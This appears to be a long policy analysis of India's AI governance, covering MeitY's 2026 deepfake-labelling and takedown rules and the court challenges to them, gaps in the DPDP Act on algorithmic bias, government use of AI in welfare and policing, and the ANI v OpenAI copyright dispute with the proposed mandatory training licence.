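The labelling rules of February 2026 are the government's best evidence that it can regulate AI without a new law. MeitY published a draft on 22 October 2025 and had the rules in force by 20 February 2026, whereas officials have been discussing the Digital India Act since 2022. But MeitY can use only its powers under the IT Act, which cover only some AI companies, and the Act's penalties for failing to label are weak.

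### What changed between the draft and the final rules

MeitY proposed rules on "synthetically generated information" because people were using deepfakes to spread misinformation, according to Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm. The draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, differs a good deal from the final text, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, including in how it defines that term.

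| | Draft (October 2025) | Final rules (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any computer-made or computer-altered information that reasonably appears authentic, including text | Images, audio and video that appear real and show a person or event that viewers would probably take for a real one |
| Exemptions | None | Routine or good-faith editing; ordinary documents and teaching materials; aids such as translation |
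| Visible or audible label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of a recording | "Prominent", with a spoken notice at the start of audio |
| Embedded metadata | An alternative to a label, if people could see or hear it | Required as well as a label, where technically feasible |
| Removal after a court order or government notice | 36 hours (unchanged) | 3 hours |
| Action on complaints about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours (unchanged) | 2 hours |

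Under the draft definition, an office worker who used software to tidy up a report might have had to label it. MeitY narrowed the definition after companies and others raised concerns, according to Mondaq. According to the ministry's guidance, reported by ThePrint, removing background noise, steadying a shaky video and correcting its colours do not meet the definition. The exemption for documents does not cover documents forged with AI.

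The 10 per cent rule would have been clumsy, because the maker of a 30-minute AI-voiced podcast would have had to keep a disclosure audible for the first three minutes. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that observers saw the new standard as allowing for technical and creative differences. The standard also lets a platform decide that small grey text is prominent enough.

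Text is now outside the labelling duties, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so a fake news article written by a chatbot needs no label. However, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, included synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes in the Lok Sabha in August, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

After asking for comments on draft labelling rules, MeitY added the most controversial change, which shortened the deadlines for removing content. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* notes that the new deadlines apply to all unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. In March MediaNama (2026), a technology news site, filed a request under the Right to Information Act asking whether MeitY had consulted anyone about the three-hour limit.

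Officials say the earlier 36-hour limit was too long once a post had gone viral. That is a good reason to act quickly on a sexual deepfake, where the harm is obvious and spreads fast. The argument for a three-hour limit is weaker when a post allegedly defames a politician, since a court might need months to decide whether the post is unlawful.

MeitY also made mistakes in the final text. The rules cited the code of criminal procedure as a source of offences without mentioning the criminal code, so MeitY published its *Corrigenda* (2026) six days after they took effect.

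### One AI-made video, from the tool to a social network

If a travel agent uses an online tool to make a realistic video advertisement showing an invented family on a houseboat and posts it on a large social network, the video is lawful but needs a label.

The company that runs the tool must label the video and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the tool, not the travel agent. The company must not let users remove the label or metadata. It must also take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful content, and warn them about the penalties.

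When the travel agent uploads the video, the social network must ask whether it is synthetic and check the answer with suitable technical tools. If either the answer or the check confirms that the video is synthetic, the network must show a label. Services below the five-million-user threshold don't have to ask or check.

| Who | Main duty | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool company, if it is an intermediary | Label the video, embed metadata and try to block unlawful content | Loss of safe harbour |
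| Travel agent | Answer the network's question truthfully | Possible suspension under the network's terms; punishment only if another law applies |
| Large social network | Ask, check and label | Loss of safe harbour |
| Any intermediary hosting unlawful content | Remove it within three hours of a court order or valid government notice | Loss of safe harbour |

The tool company has to label the video only if it is an intermediary, and Prasada did not settle whether it is in his July answer to Parliament, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The company could argue that it isn't, because a video generator creates new material instead of passing on someone else's. MeitY could reply that the IT Act's definition also covers companies that provide services connected with other people's electronic records. If the company is right, MeitY can't fix the problem by changing the rules,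 because rules can't widen a definition in the Act.

The final rules may also cover more companies than MeitY intended. The draft gave the tool company's duties to intermediaries whose services could create or alter synthetic content. The final version adds services that could publish, transmit or share it. Read literally, that includes almost every small forum and messaging app. The company running an encrypted messaging app can't see the videos users send, so it couldn't label them without changing how the app works. MeitY could issue a short amendment to clarify which services the rules cover.

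The penalty is a bigger problem, because the houseboat video is lawful and nobody could sue the social network over it even if the network failed to label it and lost safe harbour for it. The threat becomes serious only if courts hold that one missing label also removes the network's protection for other users' posts, which would be very harsh. The IT Act has a general penalty for breaches of rules that carry no penalty of their own, but it is too small to matter much to a large technology company. Parliament could set a proper fine for failing to label, but MeitY cannot do so by amending the rules.

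The penalty works better for harmful videos. If a rival agent used the tool to make a well-known actor appear to endorse a scam, she could complain of impersonation and the network would have two hours to act. If it ignored her complaint, it could lose safe harbour for a video that might expose it to liability.

### Whether labels work

In April 2026, two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed stricter ones because platforms' compliance had been unsatisfactory, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over ‘unsatisfactory compliance’* (2026). This was an official's judgement, not a measured rate, so it doesn't show whether platforms were missing a tenth of AI-made videos or nearly all of them.

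Tests from before the Indian rules suggest that platforms often failed to label AI-generated content. In late 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on major platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file contained Content Credentials, a widely used form of metadata that records how a piece of media was made. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. The Post used only one video, so its test can't give a reliable failure rate for any platform, but it shows that metadata is of little use to viewers unless platforms read and display it.

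Metadata is also easy to lose. Many services discard it when they compress a video. The Indian rules forbid intermediaries to enable its removal, but they can't stop a user from filming a screen with a phone, which creates a new file without the metadata. A visible label survives a screen recording, though cropping may remove it. If someone reposts the houseboat video without its metadata or label, the network has to rely on its own detection software and the new uploader's honesty, so the system works best when uploaders aren't trying to deceive anyone.

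A label may not undo a video's effect even when viewers see it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants were first warned that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even when they believed the warning. A small "AI-generated" tag would probably do no better than an explicit warning, so a label isn't a good substitute for removing a damaging fake.

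Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. The Indian rules don't cover text, but if viewers react to videos in the same way, a charity that uses AI to illustrate a true story could lose some of its audience's trust.

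Labels can still be useful despite these studies, because people have a reasonable interest in knowing how a video was made, even if the label doesn't change what they believe. But MeitY would need much better evidence to show that its rules reduce deception. It could require large platforms to publish how many synthetic posts they label, and it could pay an independent group to upload test videos every few months.

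### The fact-check unit ruling

MeitY made the labelling rules under section 87 of the IT Act and cited its powers to write guidelines for intermediaries and procedures for blocking content. The courts have struck down one amendment to the IT Rules for exceeding legal limits.

In April 2023 MeitY amended the IT Rules to require social media companies to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identified as "fake, false or misleading". The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* describes how the case developed.

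The two judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel held the amendment unconstitutional because it let the government decide what was true about itself and its terms had no objective limits. He also thought platforms would remove lawful posts to protect their safe harbour. Justice Neela Gokhale considered the challenge premature because it rested mainly on fears of misuse. In September 2024 a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel. The court found that the restrictions went beyond the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution lets the state limit speech.

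The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling and sent the case to a three-judge bench. The court also said it would set out principles for curbing misinformation online, so its decision could affect the AI rules directly.

The labelling duty should be easier to defend than the fact-check unit because labelled videos stay online and no official has to rule on whether a claim about the government is true. The label only shows viewers how a video was made.

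Patel's reasoning is a greater threat to the rule that AI tools must block synthetic content that "violates any law". Under the rule, this "includes" content that is "vulgar" or that falsely shows a person or event in a way likely to deceive. MeitY can argue that these are only examples of content that is already illegal. But no general Indian law bans every deceptive video, so "includes" could also mean that the rule adds new prohibitions. On that reading, MeitY has restricted lawful speech without asking Parliament, and in words about as vague as "misleading". Obvious satire should be safe because it is unlikely to deceive anyone, although an automated filter may still block it.

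### Challenges to the removal rules

The three-hour limit has a clearer basis in the IT Act, which requires intermediaries to remove unlawful material "expeditiously", so MeitY can argue that it has only defined that word. The stronger objection is to who can start the countdown and how little chance the user has to respond.

The government has two ways to get content taken down. Under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, it can order blocking on limited grounds, through a procedure with some safeguards. Under Section 79, it can notify an intermediary that content is unlawful on any legal ground. Nishith Desai Associates note that the two routes overlap, so officials can use the broader one. The company X made the same argument in the Karnataka High Court, which dismissed its case in September 2025.

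Officials send many Section 79 notices through Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal. The Wire obtained the portal's manuals and reported that officials can request removals in bulk. If an agency sent 200 links at once, a single reviewer would have less than a minute to check each one before the deadline. The platform would have good reason to remove everything, since it would lose almost nothing by wrongly removing a post but could lose safe harbour by missing the deadline. The rules also state that removing content to comply with them will not endanger safe harbour.

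Wrongful removals are already a practical concern. Ashwine Kumar Singh reported in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* in August 2026 that platforms were increasingly restricting posts by journalists, activists and political parties after Section 79 notices. This doesn't prove the shorter deadline caused the increase, because officials were already sending such notices before February.

Several cases are testing these powers:

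- Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani challenged Sahyog and the rule behind its notices in the Bombay High Court, according to Bar and Bench's *Kunal Kamra and Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani move Bombay High Court*. They filed before MeitY shortened the deadline.
- On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice against a news company's Facebook page, as Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reported. The officer was too junior to issue it. The judge also held that users must receive a copy of the notice when the platform does, although the rules do not mention this.
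- On 19 November the Delhi High Court asked for responses to a petition from the legal news site LiveLaw, which wants two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings restored. According to LiveLaw (2026), the petition also challenges mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules.

The LiveLaw case comes closest to directly testing the February amendments. Before February, large platforms had to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain material, such as child abuse images and exact copies of posts they had already removed. They now have to use such tools. A court request for responses is only a first step and does not indicate who will win.

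The October ruling seems to have had some effect. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a MeitY advisory had asked platforms to show affected users the government's notices. This is an improvement, because people can hardly challenge a notice they haven't seen. But the judge put the duty on the authorities, while the advisory puts it on platforms and leaves out Section 69A orders.

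### MeitY's later drafts

On 30 March 2026, the day Parliament received the committee's report on AI, MeitY published another draft amendment to the IT Rules. Under the draft, platforms that did not follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and operating procedures would risk losing safe harbour. Until then, platforms could delay acting on an advisory or contest it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

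This would make it even easier for MeitY to impose duties. The ministry has to publish rules in the official gazette and lay them before Parliament, but it can issue an advisory within hours. If the new rule had applied in March 2024, an intermediary that ignored that month's advisory on AI models could have lost safe harbour over a permission requirement that MeitY dropped two weeks later.

The digital-rights group SFLC.in objected that the draft would make advisories binding without oversight by legislators. The draft would also extend parts of the government's system for regulating online news to ordinary users who post about current affairs. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for the draft to be withdrawn because these users might censor themselves. Amnesty International (2026) objected that MeitY was adding to rules whose earlier versions were still before the courts.

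In April MeitY added the stricter labelling proposal to the same draft. A label would have to stay on screen for the whole video, not just the opening seconds, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). This is sensible because people often share short clips from the middle of longer videos, but it would not help with videos that platforms fail to recognise as synthetic. Outlook Money reported that MeitY extended the deadline for comments to 7 May.

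On 22 August an official said MeitY might bring the rule on advisories into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Doing so would give the part that would most increase the ministry's power priority over the label that would help viewers.

### What the committee wanted Parliament to consider

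The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had asked for labels before MeitY published its first draft. In its September 2025 report, which Sriram (2025) summarises in *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News*, the committee also asked the government to consider licences for people who make AI content, stricter fines for intermediaries that repeatedly offend, and an independent regulator.

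MeitY took five months to require labels through rules, but it could not use rules to license individual creators or set up an independent regulator with the power to fine. The IT Act's power to write guidelines for intermediaries does not extend that far. Those measures would need a statute, and Parliament should be especially wary of licences. Millions of people can now make an AI video on a phone, and a government that can refuse them permission to publish could use that power to silence its critics.

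The committee's action-taken report of August 2026 asked the government to bring MeitY's draft amendments before Parliament soon. According to The Week, the drafts contain a definition of synthetically generated information, compulsory labels, metadata and checks by large platforms. All these provisions had been in force since February, so the committee was most likely relying on an old reply again. On 6 August Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the duties already applied.

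The request would still make sense if the committee wanted Parliament to vote on the rules, which took effect without a vote. A bill would let members debate the three-hour limit, which was not in the draft MeitY released for comment. They could keep the two-hour deadline for intimate images, allow more time for disputed political posts, and set a fine for platforms that fail to label.

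## Bias, opaque decisions and the government's own use of AI

Rules on deepfakes and labelling don't help people when an automated system wrongly refuses them a loan or a food ration. The government pointed mainly to the DPDP Act for such cases. In paragraph 18 of Part II, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology relays the Home Ministry's view that the Act will help prevent algorithmic discrimination and requires "transparency in automated decision-making". The Act contains no rule on algorithmic discrimination or on transparency in automated decisions, and its exemptions are widest for the state.

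### The DPDP Act compared with the ministry's description

The Act's main duties start only in May 2027, and they are narrower than the ministry told the committee.

| Home Ministry's description | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Helps to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No ban on discrimination. Data used for a decision about someone must be complete, accurate and consistent (s. 8(3)) |
| Requires transparency in automated decisions | No right to know that software made a decision, or why. People can get a summary of the data they consented to share and how the company processes it (s. 11) |
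| Limits data to what a stated purpose needs | Broadly correct where a company relies on consent (s. 6) |
| Helps to prevent unlawful surveillance by state actors | Most duties do not apply to the investigation of offences, and the government can exempt whole agencies (s. 17) |
| Lets people seek redress for misuse | They can complain to the company and then to the Data Protection Board (s. 13), which cannot award them compensation |
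| Fines of up to ₹250 crore for unauthorised use of data | Generally up to ₹50 crore. The higher limit is for poor security |

The accuracy duty is the most useful of these provisions. It would help an applicant whom a lender had confused with a defaulter of the same name, but it would not protect her from a model that used accurate data and still gave lower scores to people from her community.

The 2025 rules go slightly further for "significant data fiduciaries", which the government designates according to factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. These fiduciaries must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year, and check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. But "rights" may cover only those in the Act, which do not include equal treatment.

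The ministry's description fits earlier drafts of the data protection law better than the 2023 Act. The 2019 bill listed discriminatory treatment as a harm, along with the denial of a service because of an "evaluative decision". In 2021 a joint parliamentary committee proposed making companies disclose information about the fairness of their algorithms. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 contains none of these provisions. PRS Legislative Research's summary of the AI report nevertheless repeats that the Act regulates aspects of profiling and bias.

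### Exemptions for the state and for public data

The state can use personal data to provide a subsidy or benefit without asking for fresh consent if the person has consented to such use before, or if the data is already in a government database that the central government has notified. The rights to see and correct data apply only to data that a person agreed to share, so a family might have no right under the Act to correct a vehicle record that an official had matched to them. The official would still have a duty to use accurate data.

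The Act's duty to keep data accurate does not apply when the data is used to prevent, detect or investigate an offence, though the police must still keep it secure. The central government can also exempt an agency from the entire Act on grounds such as national security and public order. It can exempt start-ups from the accuracy and access duties, which could affect customers of a new online lender.

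The Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves. An employer could therefore collect a job applicant's public posts and have a model rate her character, and it would have no obligations to her under the Act, even if the rating was absurd.

The Home Ministry took a still broader view of public data (Part I, paragraph 86). It told the committee that security agencies may collect names, phone numbers, social media posts and profiles from dating and matrimonial sites, and that "privacy is never violated" because they take only public material. That is wrong as a general statement, because the Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy* (2017) that privacy is a fundamental right and that people do not lose it merely by being in a public place. A database that combines someone's posts, dating profile and phone number can reveal far more than any one of them alone.

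### What other laws add

Article 14 of the Constitution guarantees equality before the law and forbids arbitrary state action. Article 15 forbids the state from discriminating solely on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Both bind ministries, state governments and government-owned banks, but generally not private companies.

India has no general law against discrimination by private businesses, though some statutes do bind them, including those that protect transgender people and people with disabilities. The Constitution also prohibits some discrimination in access to "shops", a word the Supreme Court in 2011 read widely enough to include private services. A rejected borrower could argue that a lender is a shop, but she would have to take the question to court at her own expense.

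Consumer law covers banking and finance and treats deliberately withholding relevant information as a deficiency in service. However, it defines a consumer as someone who has paid or promised to pay for a service, so a person whose loan application failed may not qualify.

Sector rules are more useful. The RBI tells banks not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion when they lend, and to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. SEBI, the stock-market regulator, makes the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, even if they bought it from someone else. The telecom department's engineering centre has published a standard for testing AI systems for bias, but it is voluntary.

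### A loan refused by a private bank

Suppose a nurse applies to a private bank for a personal loan of ₹3 lakh. The bank's model has no information about her religion, but it gives lower scores to applicants from her neighbourhood, where most people are Muslim. The bank rejects her application and gives "low internal score" as the reason.

She can ask for her credit report and have mistakes in it corrected. If the correction takes more than 30 days, RBI rules entitle her to ₹100 for each day after that. From May 2027 she can also ask the bank for a summary of her data and the names of companies it shared the data with. She still won't learn from any of these how much her address counted against her.

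She could complain to the RBI's ombudsman that "low internal score" is not a proper reason. But the ombudsman does not hear complaints about a lender's commercial judgement, and the bank will say that refusing a risky loan is a commercial judgement. To prove religious discrimination, she would need to compare approval rates for similar applicants from different neighbourhoods, and only the bank has those figures. Even if the Data Protection Board fined the bank for some related breach, the money would go to the government.

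The committee knew of the problem by March 2025, when members asked whether anyone had checked the models of private financial technology companies for bias. Officials from the Department of Financial Services warned at the same sitting that AI models can be hard to interpret. The committee repeats the warning in paragraph 15 of Part II, but it makes no recommendation about lending and says only that it hopes tax tools will become more user-friendly.

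The RBI could close much of this gap without Parliament by using its guidance on lenders' models to make banks compare approval rates across communities and report large differences. Banks would first need a lawful and careful way to estimate applicants' religion or caste, since most banks do not record it.

### A food card cancelled in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana denied subsidised food to Bismillah Bee's family in Hyderabad after its Samagra Vedika system recorded her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated the case for Al Jazeera in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

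Samagra Vedika gathers records from many government databases and estimates which ones belong to the same person, a technique called entity resolution. Indian names often have several spellings and many people share them, so the software has to work with near matches. In this case it apparently confused Syed Ali with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, according to the investigation, although some cancellations came before the system. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to visit households and recheck cards cancelled since 2016. By July they had decided 205,734 applications and found 15,471 of the households (7.5 per cent) eligible. This partly supports the state, because officials judged that most of the households they rechecked did not qualify. But it also means that at least 15,471 households had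 lost food they were entitled to, and families who had moved away or given up would not have applied.

| | The nurse | The family in Telangana |
|---|---|---|
| Can learn | The main reasons, her credit history and, from May 2027, a summary of data she agreed to share | The reasons for the decision, under the Right to Information Act |
| Can contest | Wrong data and inadequate reasons | The decision itself, before a grievance officer or a court |
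| Can recover | A small sum for slow corrections, but not the loan | The card and possibly an allowance for missed food |

The family has much stronger rights than the nurse. It has a statutory right to food, and Article 14 generally requires the state to give people notice and a hearing before taking a benefit away. But those rights did not stop the cancellations, and a family that depends on subsidised rice can rarely afford a lawyer. Some families had lost their cards up to six years before the recheck.

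### What the committee heard about the police

Plans for the national police database include the same matching technique. In paragraph 71 of Part I, the Home Ministry lists features that the National Crime Records Bureau has "envisaged" for CCTNS 2.0, the next version of the system that connects police stations. Some are clerical, such as correcting grammar and suggesting which offences fit a complaint. Others would link cases in different states to one suspect and build a "criminal profile", or predict where crimes might happen so officers could plan patrols.

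One entry, headed "Person-Based", covers profiling suspects and identifying repeat offenders. The software would take in lists of offenders and predict "risk scores for entities". The entry is about people, so ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026), published on the day Parliament received the committee's report, was right that the scores would apply to individuals. The ministry mentions only offender lists, though "citizens" in the headline suggests that the police would score the whole population. The ministry does not explain what the scores would measure, who would see them or whether anyone could challenge one.

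Offender lists are a poor basis for such scores. Indian police keep "history sheets" on people they regard as habitual offenders, and in 2024 the Supreme Court urged states not to open them mechanically on innocent people from disadvantaged communities. If officers have watched one community more closely, they will have recorded more of its offences, and software trained on those records will rate its members as riskier. Officers who act on the scores will then watch the community even more closely.

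The Central Bureau of Investigation, the main federal investigating agency, told the committee in January 2026 that it uses facial recognition to detect suspicious people and activity. The Home Ministry is also building a system that will match photographs taken under a 2022 law on identifying convicts and other people in criminal cases. That law lets the police photograph people they have arrested, but it sets no rules for scanning a crowd.

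The ministry told the committee that facial recognition has a "relatively high degree of accuracy", but gave no figure. Even a system that wrongly matched one face in 1,000 would flag about 100 innocent people in a crowd of 100,000, which might contain only a handful of wanted people. In 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation reported that Delhi Police treated a similarity score above 80 per cent as a positive match.

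The committee's record is inconsistent on whether the Enforcement Directorate used AI to investigate money laundering. ThePrint quotes the agency as saying that it did not use AI tools in those investigations, but the minutes of 27 January 2026 record its officials as saying that it used AI to investigate cases faster and to uncover hidden ownership. The agency may have started using AI between the two statements, or the minutes may describe plans as if they were current practice.

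In Part II the committee mostly welcomes police use of AI. In paragraph 17 it copies much of the Home Ministry's evidence but leaves out the table with the risk scores. It then praises the ministry's "formidable" steps and hopes the ministry will continue. It asks for no legal limits on facial recognition, profiling or predictive policing. Yet when asked about internal security, the Home Ministry had said that India still needed to enact rules for AI (paragraph 75 of Part I).

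### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving each attack. ThePrint attributes India's research on such weapons to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the military's research agency. Paragraph 95 of Part I attributes it more generally to state-owned defence companies, "organizations", academia and start-ups, and gives no details of any weapon. DRDO may be one of those "organizations". It has separately reported work on software that detects, tracks and locks on to targets.

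The Defence Ministry said autonomous weapons could reach places soldiers cannot and reduce casualties. It also conceded that nobody can fully verify the decisions of such systems, so they may do things their makers did not intend. It saw more promise in "semi-automatic control", in which AI makes recommendations. The committee repeats the benefits and the warning in paragraph 25 of Part II, but omits the ministry's preference for semi-automatic control, which was the closest the ministry came to proposing a limit. The committee could have asked whether this preference was a binding rule and who would have to approve an attack.

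ThePrint notes that the report does not mention India's position in international talks. In December 2023 India was one of four countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report on countries' views. Data protection and equality law would do little to limit such weapons. Limits would have to come from military rules, the laws of war, or a new treaty or statute.

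### The state's reasons and the critics' answer

The government has good reasons to use many of these systems. Fraud takes money from people who need it. The committee heard that an attendance app in Assam had identified and removed 400,000 "ghost students", whose names had inflated spending on meals, uniforms and textbooks. A police force that can link cases across states may catch an offender sooner. The exemptions also have a practical basis, because detectives cannot ask a suspect for consent or show him everything they know about him.

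Critics can accept all of this and still object to how far the exemptions go. Secrecy may be necessary during an investigation, but that does not explain why the police should be exempt from the DPDP Act's duty to keep data accurate. A 2018 bill drafted by a committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna would have allowed security exemptions only if a law authorised the processing and it was necessary and proportionate. The 2023 Act contains no such test. *Puttaswamy* imposes a similar one on any state intrusion into privacy, but a judge can apply it only after someone discovers the intrusion and goes to court.

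The welfare figures also need checking. The Assam figure is the number of names removed, and the committee was not told how many of them belonged to real children. The tax department was more careful about its own plans for predictive software, warning in paragraph 69 of Part I that false positives could harm honest taxpayers.

### Whether a law against "misuse" would bind the state

An AI law would in principle bind the government, because the Supreme Court held in 1967 that Indian statutes bind the state unless they exclude it, expressly or by necessary implication. But Parliament could easily add an exclusion, as it did in the DPDP Act, and prosecutors often need the government's permission to charge an official over something done on duty.

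The word "misuse" is a bigger obstacle. A constable who used facial recognition to stalk a former girlfriend would clearly be misusing it. But the officials who ran Samagra Vedika used it for its intended purpose, and an officer who relied on a risk score from CCTNS 2.0 would be doing the same. A law that punished only misuse would probably not apply to those officials or that officer, however many people the systems harmed.

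Protecting those people would require duties that apply to authorised use. For welfare, the central government could now use the orders that govern food distribution to require an official to notify a household and check the match in person before cancelling its card. Police systems are harder, because policing is a state responsibility and the central government is building the national database. Creating an independent body with the power to inspect that database, or to refuse permission to scan a crowd, would require a statute.

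## Payment to creators whose work is used to train AI

Developers train AI models on large amounts of text, music and pictures, often without asking or paying the people who made them. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI companies should pay these creators. Seven months later a Delhi judge provisionally held that OpenAI could lawfully train on a news agency's articles without permission or payment. Parliament would therefore probably have to legislate to make AI companies pay, but amending copyright law would be enough, without a separate AI law.

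### What the Copyright Act protects and allows

The Copyright Act, 1957, gives the owner of an original written, musical or artistic work, a film or a sound recording the exclusive right to copy it. The right covers how a writer expresses something, not the facts, so a newspaper may report that a bridge has collapsed but may not copy another newspaper's article about it. Copying includes storing a work electronically, and an AI developer has to store a great many works to build a training set.

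Section 52 lists uses that don't infringe copyright, including "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use (including research), for criticism or review, or for reporting current events. In India a use must first fit a purpose on the list, whereas under the American doctrine of fair use a court can accept any purpose if the use is fair overall. Fox Mandal's *Delhi High Court holds AI training to be prima facie fair dealing* notes that the Act does not expressly address AI training.

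Developers rely mainly on the words "private or personal use, including research". The 1957 phrase, "research or private study", suggests a student in a library, but Parliament widened it in 1994 and again in 2012. A developer can argue that its training set is private because nobody outside the company reads it, though a publisher can counter that the company is building a product to sell to the public.

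*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* reports that in February 2024 the commerce ministry said existing law was sufficient and developers needed permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing. This left open whether training fell outside fair dealing. MeitY wanted copyright law reviewed for gaps but also cited intellectual property law as a reason not to rush into an AI law.

### ANI's case against OpenAI

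The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024. ANI alleged that OpenAI had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. ANI asked for an interim injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the trial ended. Justice Amit Bansal held 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. The last was on 27 March 2026, the day the parliamentary committee adopted its AI report. He refused the injunction on 24 July.

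According to the Delhi High Court's judgment in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), the court's two independent advisers disagreed about how copyright applies to storing works for AI training. Professor Arul George Scaria argued that OpenAI only extracts patterns from ANI's articles, and that storing a work does not infringe copyright unless someone then reproduces it. The advocate Adarsh Ramanujan argued that storage is itself copying, even if the developer deletes the file after training.

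The judge accepted that OpenAI's temporary storage engaged ANI's right to control copying, but held that fair dealing protected the storage, according to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*. He said that developers use scraped data privately and don't give the public access to it, according to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news to train*.

His reasoning draws a good deal on a 2004 Canadian Supreme Court decision, as Geist (2026) points out in *From CCH to ChatGPT*. The Canadian court read "research" broadly enough to include lawyers working for paying clients, which helps explain how a commercial company can qualify. The comparison is weaker on scale, since a law library that photocopies a few cases takes far less than a company that copies much of the web.

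ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers also failed. ChatGPT can look up web pages before it answers, and the judge found that the resulting answers were not similar enough to ANI's articles. ANI had not shown that the model had memorised its articles. A songwriter who could show that a chatbot reproduced her lyrics word for word would have a better case, even if the training was lawful.

These findings are provisional and do not bind the judge who decides the case after trial. But SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) notes that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have far more influence than their formal status suggests. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the order as the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright and calls it a narrow escape for OpenAI.

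Both sides have challenged the ruling. ANI argues that India's Copyright Act allows fair dealing, not the broader American fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). On 15 September, the appeal court refused to restrain OpenAI before hearing from the company, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026).

OpenAI disputes the finding that Indian copyright law applies. In a 21 November filing, it argued that opening an article is not itself an infringement and that the Copyright Act doesn't cover training on foreign servers, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). ANI replies that training begins when OpenAI takes articles from ANI's website in India. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December.

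If OpenAI wins on this point, Indian publishers may be unable to use Indian copyright law against models trained abroad. An Indian start-up that trained its model in Bengaluru would still have to comply with that law. This would be odd, because one of the judge's reasons for refusing the injunction was that it would harm Indian developers.

### The proposed mandatory licence

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), the part of the commerce ministry that oversees copyright, set up an eight-member committee on AI and copyright on 28 April 2025. The committee issued the first part of its working paper on 8 December, according to Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025). It proposed a scheme called "One Nation, One License, One Payment", under which developers would not need permission to train AI on copyrighted work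 but would have to pay for using it. The committee did not decide whether such training infringes copyright.

| Question | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Who may train, and on what? | Any AI developer, on copyrighted works it has accessed lawfully |
| Can creators refuse? | No |
| Who collects the money? | A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), made up of rights holders' organisations |
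| Who sets the rate? | A committee appointed by the government, as a share of revenue; courts could review the rate |
| When does a developer start paying? | When it launches a product commercially |
| Does past training count? | Yes, royalties would also apply retrospectively |

BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes the collecting body and the retrospective royalties. The journalist Aakriti Bansal (2025) pointed out in *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out* that creators would not be able to refuse to license their work.

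The lawful access condition would give creators some control. A developer would presumably still have to buy a novel or subscribe to a newspaper before training on it, and a pirated copy would not qualify.

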